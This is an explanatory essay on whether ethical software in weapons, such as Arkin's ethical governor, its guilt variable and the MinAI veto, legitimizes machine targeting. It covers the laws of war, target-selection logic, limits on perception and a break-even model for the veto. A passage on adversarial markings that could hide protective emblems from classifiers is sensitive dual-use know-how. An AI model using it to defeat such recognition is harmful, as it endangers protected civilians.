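# Whether building ethical reasoning into weapons legitimizes delegating killing to machines

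## Background: what is delegated, and what counts as an ethical machine

Machine ethics is a field between computer science and philosophy whose researchers try to build machines that behave as morality requires. Some have designed weapons software that checks a planned attack against legal or ethical rules and stops the attack if it would break one. Other roboticists and arms control campaigners object that such software will make a weapon seem acceptable to trust with killing, and that the people who use it will feel less responsible for the dead. Much of the dispute depends on who or what picked the target.

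### One strike, three weapons

Suppose a commander orders an attack on an enemy supply depot. Her staff have checked that enemy troops are using the depot and that no civilians are near it. After launch, a civilian ambulance marked with a red cross drives up to the gate.

If the weapon is an ordinary guided missile, it flies to the coordinates that the staff entered, regardless of the ambulance. A person can save the ambulance only if they are watching, understand what has happened and still have a working link to the missile.

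A veto-only weapon attacks a target that people have chosen, but it can abort the attack. Galliott and Scholz (2018) proposed such a design in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons* and called it MinAI, short for minimally-just artificial intelligence. As the weapon approaches the target, image-recognition software looks for protected things, such as the Red Cross emblem or a signal of surrender. The weapon aborts if it detects one that the targeting staff did not expect to be there. If the software works, a weapon sent to strike a depot would spare an unexpected ambulance there, even with nobody watching.

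With an autonomous weapon, the commander does not pick the depot. She might switch on an armed drone that circles over a district for six hours and carries a stored description of what a depot looks like. The drone's sensors match a building to the description. She may not know that this building exists, let alone that an ambulance has stopped outside it. The drone might also carry rule-checking software that detects the ambulance and blocks the shot, but here the software would be checking a target that no person had picked.

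### What the commander hands over

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Many states share this definition. Sensors trigger the strike when something in the environment fits a generalized target profile, such as a shape, a heat or radar signature, or a speed. The definition includes landmines, since it does not require artificial intelligence, but excludes missiles that lock on to a target people have already chosen. It also excludes a veto-only weapon, because the weapon's software can call off an attack but cannot select a target.

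A weapon's classification stays the same even if a person can switch it off. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) gives the example of a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in an area. The commander who turned it on can turn it off again, but while it is on, the gun itself selects targets and fires, usually faster than a person could follow.

Armed forces today use autonomous weapons mostly for narrow tasks, against incoming missiles, radars and warships, and generally where there are no civilians. A human operator supervises almost all of these weapons in real time. The ICRC sees these limits loosening as militaries work on swarms, AI in targeting and weapons that search for a wider range of targets. The drone hunting for depots in an inhabited district is part of that trend.

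Delegation here means leaving a machine to decide whom or what to attack, a decision a person would otherwise make. The ICRC would object to part of that description, because in its view a human always decides to launch, and the judgment that an attack is lawful cannot pass to a machine process. But the user no longer chooses, and often does not know, the particular target or the time and place of the strike. Before switching the weapon on, she therefore has to satisfy herself that every strike it might make would be lawful, throughout its area and period of operation, allowing for any change she could reasonably foresee.

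Lawful here means lawful under international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. Three of its rules recur throughout the debate.

Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects, and to spare anyone who is wounded or surrendering. A target's status can change. A grocery warehouse is a military objective only while troops use it, whereas a tank is one by its nature. For this reason, the ICRC would limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military objectives by nature.

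Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker should expect civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Destroying a few crates of boots would not justify killing an ambulance crew. Destroying a store of missiles due for launch that evening is a harder case, and the law sets no numerical threshold for deciding it.

Precautions in attack are the steps an attacker must take, where feasible, to spare civilians. They include verifying the target, choosing a weapon that limits the harm, and cancelling or suspending an attack once it becomes apparent that it would break either of the other two rules. When the ambulance arrives, the attacker must cancel or suspend the attack. The ICRC adds that technical features such as a self-deactivation mechanism do not by themselves fulfil the duty, so a commander who fits a weapon with a veto would still have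 to take precautions herself.

### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

Whether any of these weapons is "ethical" depends on what the word means. The usual starting point is *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics* (2006), in which the Dartmouth philosopher James Moor distinguishes four kinds of ethical machine. He restated the scheme in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007) and *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009). His examples are mostly civilian, but each kind has a military counterpart.

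An ethical-impact agent is any machine whose actions do good or harm, whether or not anyone intended it. Moor gives the example of the robot jockeys that replaced children in Qatar's camel races. A guided missile is also an ethical-impact agent.

An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety, as when a cash machine limits daily withdrawals. In a military example from 1907, states agreed that certain sea mines must become harmless once their users lose control of them. Such a mine deactivates without containing any representation of a rule about sparing merchant ships.

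An explicit ethical agent represents ethical rules or values and uses them to choose its actions. The standard military example is the ethical governor, a software module designed by the American roboticist Ronald Arkin. It checks each lethal action a robot proposes against encoded rules before allowing it.

A full ethical agent makes ethical judgments across a wide range of situations and can often justify them. Moor adds the features that philosophers usually ascribe to such agents: consciousness, intentionality (having thoughts that are about something) and free will. The commander is a full ethical agent, but no weapon is.

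A weapon's place on this scale does not determine whether it is autonomous. A sea mine is autonomous under the ICRC's definition, though its only ethical safeguard is a mechanism that makes it inert. A veto-only weapon has much more elaborate safeguards but is not autonomous. So having ethical software does not mean a weapon can choose its own targets, though some people make that inference.

The veto-only weapon is hard to classify among Moor's kinds of ethical agent. Its constraints are few and hard-coded, and Galliott and Scholz consider it an advantage that the system has little to interpret. This suggests an implicit agent. But *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey by Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), calls a machine explicit if its programming or reasoning directly contains normative premises, and "do not strike a protected emblem" is such a premise. Moor allowed that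 the difference between implicit and explicit may be a matter of degree.

Moor's full description of an explicit ethical agent is also more demanding than his short definition. Such a machine would handle a variety of situations and resolve conflicts between principles in a way that fits the facts. He called such robots futuristic in 2007 and again in 2009. So a module that checks proposed shots against a list of prohibitions may count as explicit under the short definition and still be far from what he described.

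Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, argues that the ethical agents below the top of Moor's scale are not agents at all. Tolmeijer and colleagues complain that Moor never defines a moral agent, which leaves open whether an autopilot is one. The roboticist Alan Winfield, in *How ethical is your ethical robot*, sees a huge gulf between explicit and full agents, because a full agent would almost certainly need something close to human intelligence.

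That gulf matters little for weapons, because the disputed designs do not depend on crossing it. Galliott and Scholz themselves say that autonomous systems are unlikely in the near term to act in ways that would make them morally responsible. The debate is about machines in the middle of Moor's scale, which apply rules but are not moral agents, and about how the people around such a machine are affected when its makers call it ethical.

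### Legitimation and justification

Legitimizing a practice here means making people accept it, whether or not it deserves acceptance, while justifying it means showing that it is right. Either can happen without the other. Voters might come to accept weapons that pick their own targets even though the weapons often hit the wrong ones, or they might keep rejecting a weapon that would save lives.

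Moor argues that people can have good reasons to keep a decision away from a machine even if the machine would make it well. He imagines a robot that is perfectly able to decide what a woman should have for her next meal, and says she would still be justified in wanting to decide for herself. By the same reasoning, it might be wrong to let a weapon choose targets even if it never misjudged one. But Moor also gave the growing use of drones and "battle bots" near civilians as a reason to pursue machine ethics.

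The suspicion that calling something "ethical" can help legitimize it extends beyond weapons. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, compares the use of "ethical" in industry and policy discussions to the earlier use of "green", and lists the military among the institutions tempted to talk about ethics to keep a good image and carry on as before. This observation is about motives, and showing that such talk works would require evidence about what people actually accept.

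### The parties and their arguments

Roboticists are on both sides of the debate. Arkin built the governor, while Noel Sharkey, in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, called for a prohibition on lethal targeting by free-ranging robots. Sharkey said that misunderstandings about the limits of robots and AI were a major obstacle to a prohibition. He then wrote *Wishful mnemonics and autonomous killing machines* (2013) with Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology. Much of the critics' case derives from this paper, which takes the phrase "wishful mnemonics" from a computer scientist who used it for program labels that express what the programmer hopes the code will do.

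The best-known arms control advocate is the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now usually called Stop Killer Robots. Its spokesperson called new international laws on autonomous weapons "definitely feasible" in *Artificial Intelligence*, a March 2026 news report by heise online. The ICRC also wants binding rules that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest.

Among military ethicists, Galliott and Scholz offer the fullest defence of ethical machinery. Galliott directed a research group at the Australian Defence Force Academy, and Scholz ran a defence research centre. Both work close to the institutions that would buy such weapons. Galliott and Scholz (2020) acknowledge the other side's worry in *The Case for Ethical AI in the Military*, listing "complacency and responsibility transfer" among the possible consequences of their own design.

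The debate about autonomous weapons is older and broader than the one about ethical machinery. In *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, Michael Horowitz divides the ethical part of that broader debate into three questions: whether the weapons can operate effectively, whether humans can remain accountable for them, and whether delegating life-and-death decisions inherently undermines human dignity. The argument over ethical machinery touches all three but focuses on the effect of putting the rules inside the weapon and advertising that they are there.

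Laid out in steps, the critics' argument runs:

1. A weapon that applies encoded rules makes no ethical judgments. The word "ethical" expresses its designers' hopes.
2. Officials, soldiers and voters who hear the word suppose that the weapon does the judging that a person used to do.
3. Supposing this, they more readily accept leaving the choice of targets to machines, and the people who build and use the weapons take less responsibility for the results.
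4. They ought not to accept it, because choosing whom to kill is a decision that people must make and answer for.

The critics conclude that ethical machinery wins delegated killing an acceptance it does not deserve.

The defenders' argument, in the form that suits a veto-only weapon, runs:

1. Armed forces already attack with weapons that cannot recognise an ambulance or a hospital, and protected people die as a result.
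2. A veto can stop an attack that people have ordered. It cannot start one.
3. So a weapon with a veto never does harm that the same weapon without it would not have done, and sometimes it does less.
4. States ought to adopt an available measure that spares protected people and harms nobody.

Galliott and Scholz conclude that states have a moral duty to develop such weapons. They read the campaign's position as a call to ban AI in weapons altogether, and argue that campaigners may therefore be hindering efforts to save lives.

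A robot with an ethical governor needs a different argument, because it can propose its own targets. The natural comparison is with human soldiers. *Warfare* quotes a Pentagon official, Gordon Johnson, who said in 2005 that robots feel no hunger or fear and do not forget their orders. The entry also cites research suggesting that up to 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines would not report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. The argument is that if a governed robot would break the rules less often than those troops do, replacing them protects civilians. This argument compares a machine's choices with a person's, so anyone who makes it accepts the delegation that the veto-only design avoids.

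The two numbered arguments conflict at their third steps. The defenders compare a weapon with and without a veto on the same strike, so they treat people's choices of attacks and weapons as fixed. The critics predict that the label will change both.

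## How ethical rules are built into a weapon

*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) reports that Arkin's group is generally credited with the first working program in machine ethics. The program controlled the weapons of a simulated drone. Arkin proposed the project to the US Army Research Office in 2006 and received $300,000 over three years, according to *Communications of the ACM*, which added that it was unclear when, if ever, the Defense Department would use the system.

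### The ethical governor

The governor sits between the software that decides what a robot should do and the hardware that does it. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012) describes it as a bolt-on component named after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines within safe limits. When the software proposes an attack, the governor can allow it, block it or substitute a less harmful version.

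Before the governor checks any attack, someone must have authorized lethal force for the mission and accepted responsibility for it, and there must be a military need. The check has five steps.

1. Software converts sensor data, the mission map and outside intelligence into true-or-false statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" (the area where the mission allows attacks) or "the target is near a medical facility". It does this afresh each time the control software proposes an attack.
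2. The governor checks that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. Briggs (2010), in *Governing Lethal Behavior*, sets out the rule in Arkin's notation: if the certainty λ is below a threshold τ, the response is null, meaning that the robot does not act on what it has sensed.
3. The governor goes through its prohibitions, which come from the law of war and from the rules of engagement, the orders that tell a force when it may fire. One of them forbids attacking a target near a cultural landmark. If even one prohibition applies, the governor blocks the attack.
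4. The governor looks for an obligation, meaning a rule of engagement that calls for this attack, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. If it finds none, it blocks the attack.
5. The governor searches the available weapons, aiming patterns and release points for a combination that should destroy the target with acceptable harm to civilians. If there is no such combination, it blocks the attack.

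The rule can be condensed into one line. Let F₁ to Fₘ be the prohibitions and O₁ to Oₙ the obligations. Let X be the set of ways to destroy the target that break no prohibition, H(x) the civilian harm expected from option x, and H_max(N) the most harm allowed for a target of military importance N. Then

$$\text{Permit} \iff (\lambda \ge \tau)\ \wedge\ \neg(F_1 \vee \dots \vee F_m)\ \wedge\ (O_1 \vee \dots \vee O_n)\ \wedge\ \exists x \in X:\ H(x) \le H_{\max}(N)$$

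The robot may attack only if it has identified the target with enough certainty, no prohibition applies, at least one order calls for the attack, and it can carry out the attack lawfully without exceeding the harm limit.

The third condition, an explicit order to attack, is unusual because soldiers may generally attack lawful targets without one. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) argues that permission alone is not enough for a robot, and that requiring an order makes it easier to identify who is responsible for the attack. A governed robot with no order about convoys therefore does not attack them. But if all the conditions hold, the system treats firing as an obligation, so the governor's rules determine when the robot must attack as well as when it must not.

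The search in the fifth step puts a weapon's effectiveness ahead of minimizing harm, as long as the harm stays within a limit. The prototype starts with the most effective weapon, examines every release point from which that weapon would destroy the target, and keeps the least harmful one that breaks no prohibition. It tries a weaker weapon only if the harm is still above the limit. The governor may therefore choose a strong weapon when a weaker one would have harmed fewer people. The limit rises with the target's importance on a five-point scale. At level 1 the prototype allowed no collateral damage, and at level 5 it allowed even high collateral damage. Arkin's team presented these values as hypothetical.

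### One target through the rule

Take the drone that circles over a district looking for supply depots, and give it a governor. The numbers that follow are invented.

The drone matches a building to its description of a depot with a certainty of 0.94, above the threshold of 0.90, and proposes to bomb it. Its mission file prohibits attacking a target outside the kill zone, near a cultural landmark, or near a medical facility or vehicle. None of these prohibitions applies, but an order to attack enemy supply depots does. The depot ranks low in importance, so the harm limit is one expected civilian death. A bomb released from the south would also hit a block of flats and probably kill six people, while one released from the west would probably kill one. The governor chooses the western approach and permits the attack.

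The ambulance then drives up before the drone releases the bomb. If the software recognizes it, the third prohibition becomes true and the governor blocks the attack. The governor also notifies the planning software, which can look for another plan, and reports to the operator which rule the attack would have broken. If the software mistakes the ambulance for a delivery van, it produces no statement about a medical vehicle, so the prohibition stays false and the governor permits the attack.

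If certainty about the building had been 0.85 instead of 0.94, the drone would have held its fire and might have flown closer for a better look.

Arkin's team ran scenarios like this in MissionLab, a robot simulator. They set the simulated drone to attack every enemy it identified, so any restraint had to come from the governor. In one scenario, based on a 2006 incident in which the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral, the drone found enemy soldiers gathered in a cemetery. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, the drone found a convoy between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor permitted the strike after finding a release point that spared both buildings but could still kill the people in the taxi. The law of proportionality can also permit such deaths, so this was not a malfunction,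 but it means the governor may approve a strike as ethical even when the software predicts that it will kill civilians.

### The guilt variable

The governor acts before a strike. A second component, the ethical adaptor, acts afterwards. The robot estimates the damage it has done, using its own sensors and reports from people nearby, and compares this with its forecast. If the damage exceeds the forecast by more than a set margin, the adaptor adds to a running total that Arkin and colleagues call guilt, though they note that the robot feels nothing. Criticism from an operator also raises the total. Leaving out two adjustment terms that play no part in the team's example, the amount added is

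$$G = a\,(w_1 n_1 + w_2 n_2 + w_3 n_3 + w_4 n_4)$$

Here n₁ is the number of friendly casualties and n₂ is the number of civilian casualties. The other two terms measure how far civilian casualties and damage to civilian buildings exceeded what the target's importance allowed. Each w is a weight, and the factor a shrinks as the mission becomes more important.

In the team's example, an unmanned helicopter drops a guided bomb, having forecast no civilian harm. Troops on the ground discover that it has killed two civilians, and the helicopter's sensors show a badly damaged building. The weights are 1 for each civilian casualty, 50 for excess casualties and 25 for excess damage, and a mission of medium importance sets a at 0.75. The adaptor counts each excess as one step above the forecast, so

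$$G = 0.75 \times (2 \times 1 + 1 \times 50 + 1 \times 25) = 57.75$$

The total has a maximum of 100 and can only rise during a mission, unless an operator intervenes. Each class of weapon has its own cut-off, lowest for the most destructive, and a total of 57.75 is enough to disable the guided bombs. The helicopter attacks its next target with a Hellfire missile and kills more civilians than forecast, which brings the total to the maximum. The adaptor then disables every weapon until an operator overrides it or people review the mission, though the helicopter can still fly as a scout.

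The two deaths themselves account for 1.5 of the 57.75 points. Casualties beyond the robot's forecast account for 37.5, and damage to the building accounts for 18.75. Only an underestimate triggers the calculation, so the robot's self-assessment would have added nothing if it had forecast the deaths and damage correctly. The variable therefore mainly records bad forecasts. It also treats people on the two sides very differently, since a single friendly casualty has infinite weight and disables every weapon at once.

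The team chose these weights arbitrarily and called them placeholders, so it would be unfair to read them as a considered view of what a life is worth. The scenario was another simulation, meant as a proof of concept. The team had not built a planned feature that would turn lessons from a mission into new prohibitions. The adaptor can respond only to casualties that the robot or someone else reports, so the design's practical value would depend on how quickly somebody discovers the dead.

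### The responsibility advisor and the override

A third component, the responsibility advisor, checks before a mission that the operator has the authority to run it and looks up when they were last trained. The operator picks a mission from a list that a commander has approved. The screen then shows the obligations to use force one at a time, each illustrated with news cases, and the operator must accept every one. It next shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility, and the advisor passes the rules to the governor.

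During the mission, the operator can reverse the governor's decision in either direction. The operator can stop an attack the governor has permitted with one action at the console. Forcing an attack it has blocked is deliberately harder. The operator sees each prohibition the attack would break, with an explanation, and must acknowledge it. Two people must send separate authorizations, and the system reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues suggest that it may be wise to leave out this second kind of override, so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing".

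The design combines the two decisions with an "exclusive or", so the weapon can fire if the governor permits it or the operator overrides, but not if both happen. Suppose an operator overrides a permitted attack to stop it, and then an ambulance arrives and the governor withdraws permission. If the override is still on, the formula, taken literally, now allows the weapon to fire. A fielded version would have to cancel the override whenever the governor changed its decision, or keep the stop command separate.

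The team built only part of the advisor and ran a small feasibility test. An experimenter acting as an inexperienced user logged on to plan two missions, the cemetery scenario and one based on a video of an Apache helicopter crew killing a wounded man. The advisor displayed the relevant obligations and prohibitions for both missions. The team left for later experiments the question of whether operators who see such screens obey the law more often.

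### MinAI: people choose, the weapon can refuse

Galliott and Scholz wanted a much simpler design. Their MinAI weapon attacks a target that people have chosen, and it has only a basic suppressor instead of a governor. Its list of things not to hit covers protected symbols, protected places, signs of surrender (including electronic beacons), and people who are out of the fight because of wounds or capture. It aborts only for something unexpected, and it keeps a log for later review.

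The word "unexpected" allows for enemies who misuse protective symbols. An enemy might paint a red cross on an ammunition store, which is a war crime called perfidy. If staff have already spotted the fake, they can approve the target and the weapon will ignore the cross. But if they mistake a real field hospital for a fake, its red cross is also expected, so the weapon will attack.

Galliott and Scholz contrast MinAI with what they call MaxAI, or maximally-just artificial intelligence. A MaxAI weapon would reason about everything that ethics permits or requires, including proportionality. They consider Arkin's governor the most advanced step towards one. They grant that MaxAI could carry out a lethal action that ethics requires even if the engineers had not foreseen the need. But they argue that a larger set of rules creates more chances of a fatal error, especially where interests conflict,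 and that a small computer on a disposable weapon may be unable to run such a system. They consider building MinAI a duty, while building MaxAI would be supererogatory (good but not required) and might even turn out to be unethical.

Calling the governor's logic complex somewhat overstates its difficulty. Arkin and colleagues needed only first-order predicate logic, a standard formal language for statements about objects and their properties, because the law of war is fairly clear about what it forbids. The hard part is finding out whether the statements are true. MinAI also needs such statements, though fewer of them.

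| | Ethical governor | MinAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the target | The robot, within zones and types of target that people approved before the mission | The targeting staff |
| What the machine must recognize | The target, protected people and places near it, and the likely civilian harm from each way of attacking | Protected symbols, places and people, and signs of surrender, where staff did not expect them |
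| What happens when it is unsure | If unsure of the target, it holds fire and may look again. The published algorithm has no separate test for doubt about a protected object | Galliott and Scholz give no rule for doubt. The attack continues unless the weapon perceives something protected |

MinAI can only stop attacks. The drawback of this simple design is that a MinAI weapon fires by default, whereas the governor requires positive evidence before firing.

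### The perception problem

Both designs work only if the machine perceives the scene correctly. Arkin's team assumed that a robot could identify targets accurately in the confusion of battle, but acknowledged that this was mostly beyond the state of the art when they wrote. They expected machines to eventually do this better than people because machines would process information faster, use more kinds of sensors and combine data from many vantage points at once.

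Dennis and Fisher, both computer scientists at the University of Liverpool, examined how this assumption affected the tests. The governor's case studies supplied the relevant facts about the scene in advance, so the simulated drone did not have to work out from a blurred picture that it had reached a cemetery or that the people there were soldiers. The test showed that the program drew the right conclusion from accurate information, but not how often a real drone would have such information.

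Dennis and Fisher found the same gap in the civilian ethical machines they surveyed. These machines either used very simple methods to turn raw data into ethically relevant facts or took those facts from a source that was assumed to be correct for the test. They call this step particularly under-explored. It is difficult partly because different facts need different methods. Image recognition may be enough to find a red cross on a white background. To tell whether a man with raised hands is surrendering, the machine has to interpret behaviour. To estimate how many people are inside a block of flats, it needs information that a camera outside the building cannot provide. The governor needs all three kinds of fact, and MinAI needs the first two.

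Dennis and Fisher describe ETHAN, a program that chooses between emergency plans for an unmanned aircraft. Its developers proved mathematically that it would break an ethical rule only if every other available plan was worse. But each plan reached the program already labelled with the rules it would break, and the proof does not show that the labels are right. A proof of the governor's logic would have the same limit.

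Designers also have to decide how certain the software must be that it has detected an ambulance before it stops a strike. In an invented example, MinAI weapons are used in 10,000 strikes, and an ambulance turns up unexpectedly in 50 of them. The software recognizes 90% of the ambulances, so it stops 45 of those strikes and misses five. It also raises a false alarm in 2% of the other strikes, which stops 199 of them by mistake. More than four in five of the aborts are therefore mistakes, a pattern that is common when software searches for something rare. Commanders would press for a less sensitive setting, which would miss more ambulances.

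Enemies can deliberately make these errors worse. Galliott and Scholz discuss an experiment in which researchers put markings that looked like ordinary wear on stop signs, and an image classifier misidentified every one as a 45-mph speed sign. Similar markings might hide a red cross from a weapon while leaving it visible to people. A combatant might also protect a lawful target by painting a cross that only the weapon could detect. Galliott and Scholz reply that when a second team repeated the stop-sign test with software that first had to find the sign in the scene, the software made no errors. They blame the original result on the first team's use of images cropped perfectly by hand. They still want more research, and propose publishing MinAI's code and data so that others can attack and improve it. The experiments date from 2017 and 2018 and involved road signs, so they provide little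 evidence of how well a present-day missile would recognize a dusty ambulance at an angle.

Another response is to write rules that require less perception. *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology*, by Brutzman, Blais and colleagues at the US Naval Postgraduate School, proposes putting constraints such as no-fly zones, time limits and required permissions into the robot's mission orders, in a form that software can check. It argues that people could then supervise a robot ethically without constant contact. A robot can usually determine its position and the time more reliably than whether someone is surrendering, but a no-fly zone around a hospital doesn't protect an ambulance outside the zone.

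### Designs from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has changed how machines reason more than how they perceive. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026), a mathematical framework for intelligent machines in general rather than weapons specifically, proposes a running total called mechanical guilt, which grows as a machine's behaviour departs from what is acceptable. The paper distinguishes this from the governor, which judges one action at a time, and emphasizes that people could audit the total in real time. Arkin's adaptor already kept a running total, but increased it only after a strike or a criticism. *Mechanical Conscience* also describes newer governors that combine a learned estimate of risk with explicit rules about obligations, so that people can inspect and challenge the machine's reasons.

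*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) takes up an older idea, the "active shield", a weapon with built-in limits on its offensive use. A weapon that could fire only in response to an enemy's aggression could not carry out a first strike, and its owner could use that fact to reassure a rival. This is also a proposal, but the constraint is meant to protect a rival state rather than civilians near a target. The weapon would still have to recognize aggression correctly. The paper cites work from 2020 suggesting that a governor could keep autonomous weapons within humanitarian law and listing several unsolved technical challenges. It also raises adversarial robustness, the problem of building a learned model that an opponent cannot trick.

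*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) applies its method to a hypothetical autonomous weapon. The method calculates how much weight to give ethical considerations such as proportionality, whereas Arkin's team chose its guilt weights by hand. The weapon may act only if it can positively distinguish targets from non-targets, and its classifier must be right at least 88% of the time. That figure was assumed for the scenario and does not come from testing any weapon.

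Language models can apply rules written in ordinary English. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) describes a system in which a language model directs networked military equipment. When the mission is to guard a checkpoint, the system retrieves the relevant rules of engagement, and a second language model checks the first model's decisions against them. One rule forbids lethal force unless sensor evidence confirms hostile intent. Arkin's engineers would have had to define hostile intent in logic before the governor could use it. A language model can apply the phrase without a definition, which makes the rules much easier to write but the results harder to predict.

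These rules are also more careful about doubt. If the system suspects that civilians are present, it may only observe and report. If someone's intentions are ambiguous, it must fall back on defensive monitoring. A possible ambulance would therefore count in favour of holding fire, which neither the governor's published algorithm nor MinAI guarantees. Arkin's design allowed two people to force an attack, but the checkpoint rules do not allow an operator's instructions to override them. The developers used the rules both to constrain the model and to evaluate its decisions in the checkpoint mission. That evaluation tests whether the decisions follow the rules. Separate trials with real sensors would be needed to find out whether "confirmed by sensor evidence" can be relied on.

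*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) is a benchmark that assesses the targets language models choose against the legal rules on attacks and a measure from US military practice of how many civilian casualties are acceptable. It can reveal a model that picks unlawful targets even when it identifies them correctly. A model that passed would still depend on accurate information about a target, such as whether a building is a depot.

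## Whether a machine veto can only add protection

The case for the veto-only weapon starts from the fact that it can cancel only attacks that people have ordered. Every attack that goes ahead would therefore have gone ahead without the veto too. This holds however bad the software is. If it misses nine ambulances out of ten, one crew still survives, and if it never detects anything, the weapon works like an ordinary missile.

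Devitt, Scholz and colleagues (2021), in *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit*, describe the veto as a safety net under human judgment. They set out eight cases, which depend on whether the object at the target is protected, whether the operator recognizes it as protected, and whether the machine does. Without the machine, a strike hits a protected object whenever the operator fails to recognize it. The veto adds protection in only one of the eight cases, when the operator misses a protected object and the machine detects it.

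Devitt and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents in which military operations harmed civilians. In some, commanders had deliberately accepted the harm, but the vast majority came from human error: people overlooked signs that civilians were present or mistook civilians for combatants. US forces attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan in 2015, and the Saudi-led coalition attacked several hospitals in Yemen. The hospitals had reported their locations and were on no-strike lists, but the attackers believed they were hitting military targets. Most of these were short-notice attacks, for which the usual planning, including a check of the no-strike list, may work badly. A weapon could check the list automatically. For a hospital at a known address, it would need only stored coordinates and a reliable fix on its own position, not image recognition.

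### What the argument takes for granted

So far the argument shows that a veto cannot start an attack. To conclude that it can only add protection, a defender also has to assume that:

- cancelling an attack harms nobody;
- the veto stays in place, switched on and unaltered;
- people order the same number and the same kinds of attack as they would without it;
- people check their targets as carefully as before.

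Cancelling an attack can do harm, because a missile that aborts in flight still has to come down somewhere. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a weapon could break itself up on detecting a protected site, or steer clear of the area. If it broke up over a crowded town, the debris might hit people the original strike would have missed.

Mistaken aborts are probably a bigger problem. Suppose the supply depot holds missiles that the enemy will fire at a town that evening, and the software mistakes a delivery van for an ambulance and aborts the strike. This saves no ambulance crew and leaves the town exposed. Devitt and colleagues treat a wrongly cancelled strike as a military disadvantage to weigh against the humanitarian gain. But some strikes are meant to save lives, as the 2015 attack on the Afghan hospital was meant to defend troops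 on the ground. A commander whose strike is cancelled may also order another, perhaps with a bigger warhead and no veto.

None of this makes a veto a bad idea. Seat belts occasionally trap people in burning cars, but people are still much safer wearing them. It does mean that the defenders' third step, that adding a veto to a weapon never causes additional harm, is too strong. They could instead claim that vetoes prevent far more harm than they cause, which is plausible but would need evidence.

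A minimal veto would also leave some civilians unprotected. Galliott and Scholz say AI might prevent incidents such as a guided bomb hitting a railway bridge as an unsuspecting passenger train crosses it. But a weapon that looked only for the items on their list would not spare the train, which carries no red cross and has nobody surrendering on board. It also would not spare most civilians whom an operator has mistaken for fighters, since they usually have no emblem either. Hinck and colleagues write that recognizing unmarked non-combatants really means recognizing the combatants and excluding everybody else. That is the full problem of distinction, and a minimal veto was attractive because it avoided most of that problem.

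### Protection compared with what?

Whether the veto on a veto-only missile adds protection depends on what the commander would have done without it. If she would have fired the same missile anyway, it is fair to compare the missile with and without the veto. But she might instead have kept a drone overhead, with a person watching the video who could call off the strike. That person could recognize a school bus, which would not trigger the veto. If the commander gives up the watcher because the missile has a veto, the people near the target may end up with less protection than before.

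The choice of baseline matters even more for the ethical governor, which blocks attacks that an unrestrained robot would carry out. In the simulations by Arkin's team, the unrestrained robot attacked every enemy it identified, so improving on it proves little. Suppose an unrestrained robot would make 100 unlawful attacks in a campaign and a governor would block 80 of them, leaving 20. If human crews would have made ten, replacing them with governed robots would double the number of unlawful attacks, even though the governor worked well. If the crews would have made 40, the replacement would halve the number.

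So the subset argument cannot settle whether governed robots are better than soldiers, which would require comparing them. The 2,000 incidents suggest that human performance leaves a lot of room for improvement. But a count of unlawful attacks omits the times when soldiers spare enemies they could lawfully kill, which a rule-following machine does not do. An essay from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI illustrates this with the "naked soldiers" stories in Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars*, in which soldiers with a defenceless enemy in their sights are reluctant to shoot. The essay argues that an autonomous weapon removes the moment at which anybody could choose to hold back, whether out of compassion, confusion or a whim.

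The governor causes this loss because its rules oblige the robot to fire once all the conditions hold. The loss hardly applies to MinAI, because a person still decides to attack that particular target and can relent at any time before launch, as with an ordinary missile.

### When behaviour changes: an invented example

The assumptions about the people who order and check strikes are easier to assess with numbers. All the figures below are invented.

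| | Strikes ordered | Would hit something protected | Stopped by the veto | Protected objects hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No veto | 1,000 | 20 (2%) | 0 | 20 |
| Veto, same behaviour | 1,000 | 20 (2%) | 16 | 4 |
| Veto, more strikes and weaker checks | 2,000 | 120 (6%) | 96 | 24 |

The veto catches 80% of the protected objects in both rows where the weapon has one. If commanders and their staff behave as before, it cuts the number of protected objects hit from 20 to four. In the last row, commanders trust the veto and order twice as many strikes, and their staff check targets less carefully, which triples the share of strikes directed at protected objects. The weapons then hit 24 protected objects, compared with 20 when there was no veto.

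A defence ministry could honestly present that last row as progress, because the share of strikes that hit something protected has fallen from 2% to 1.2%. Whether the public should be pleased depends on what commanders would have done instead of the extra 1,000 strikes. If they would have shelled the same targets with unguided artillery, the veto weapon may well have saved lives, but if they would have left those targets alone, it has led to more deaths.

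The break-even point is easy to derive. Let N be the number of strikes without a veto and p the share of them that would hit something protected. Let N′ and p′ be the same quantities once the weapons have a veto, and d the veto's detection rate. Without the veto, the weapons hit Np protected objects. With it, they hit N′p′(1 − d). The gain has vanished when these are equal, that is, when

$$\frac{N'p'}{Np} = \frac{1}{1-d}$$

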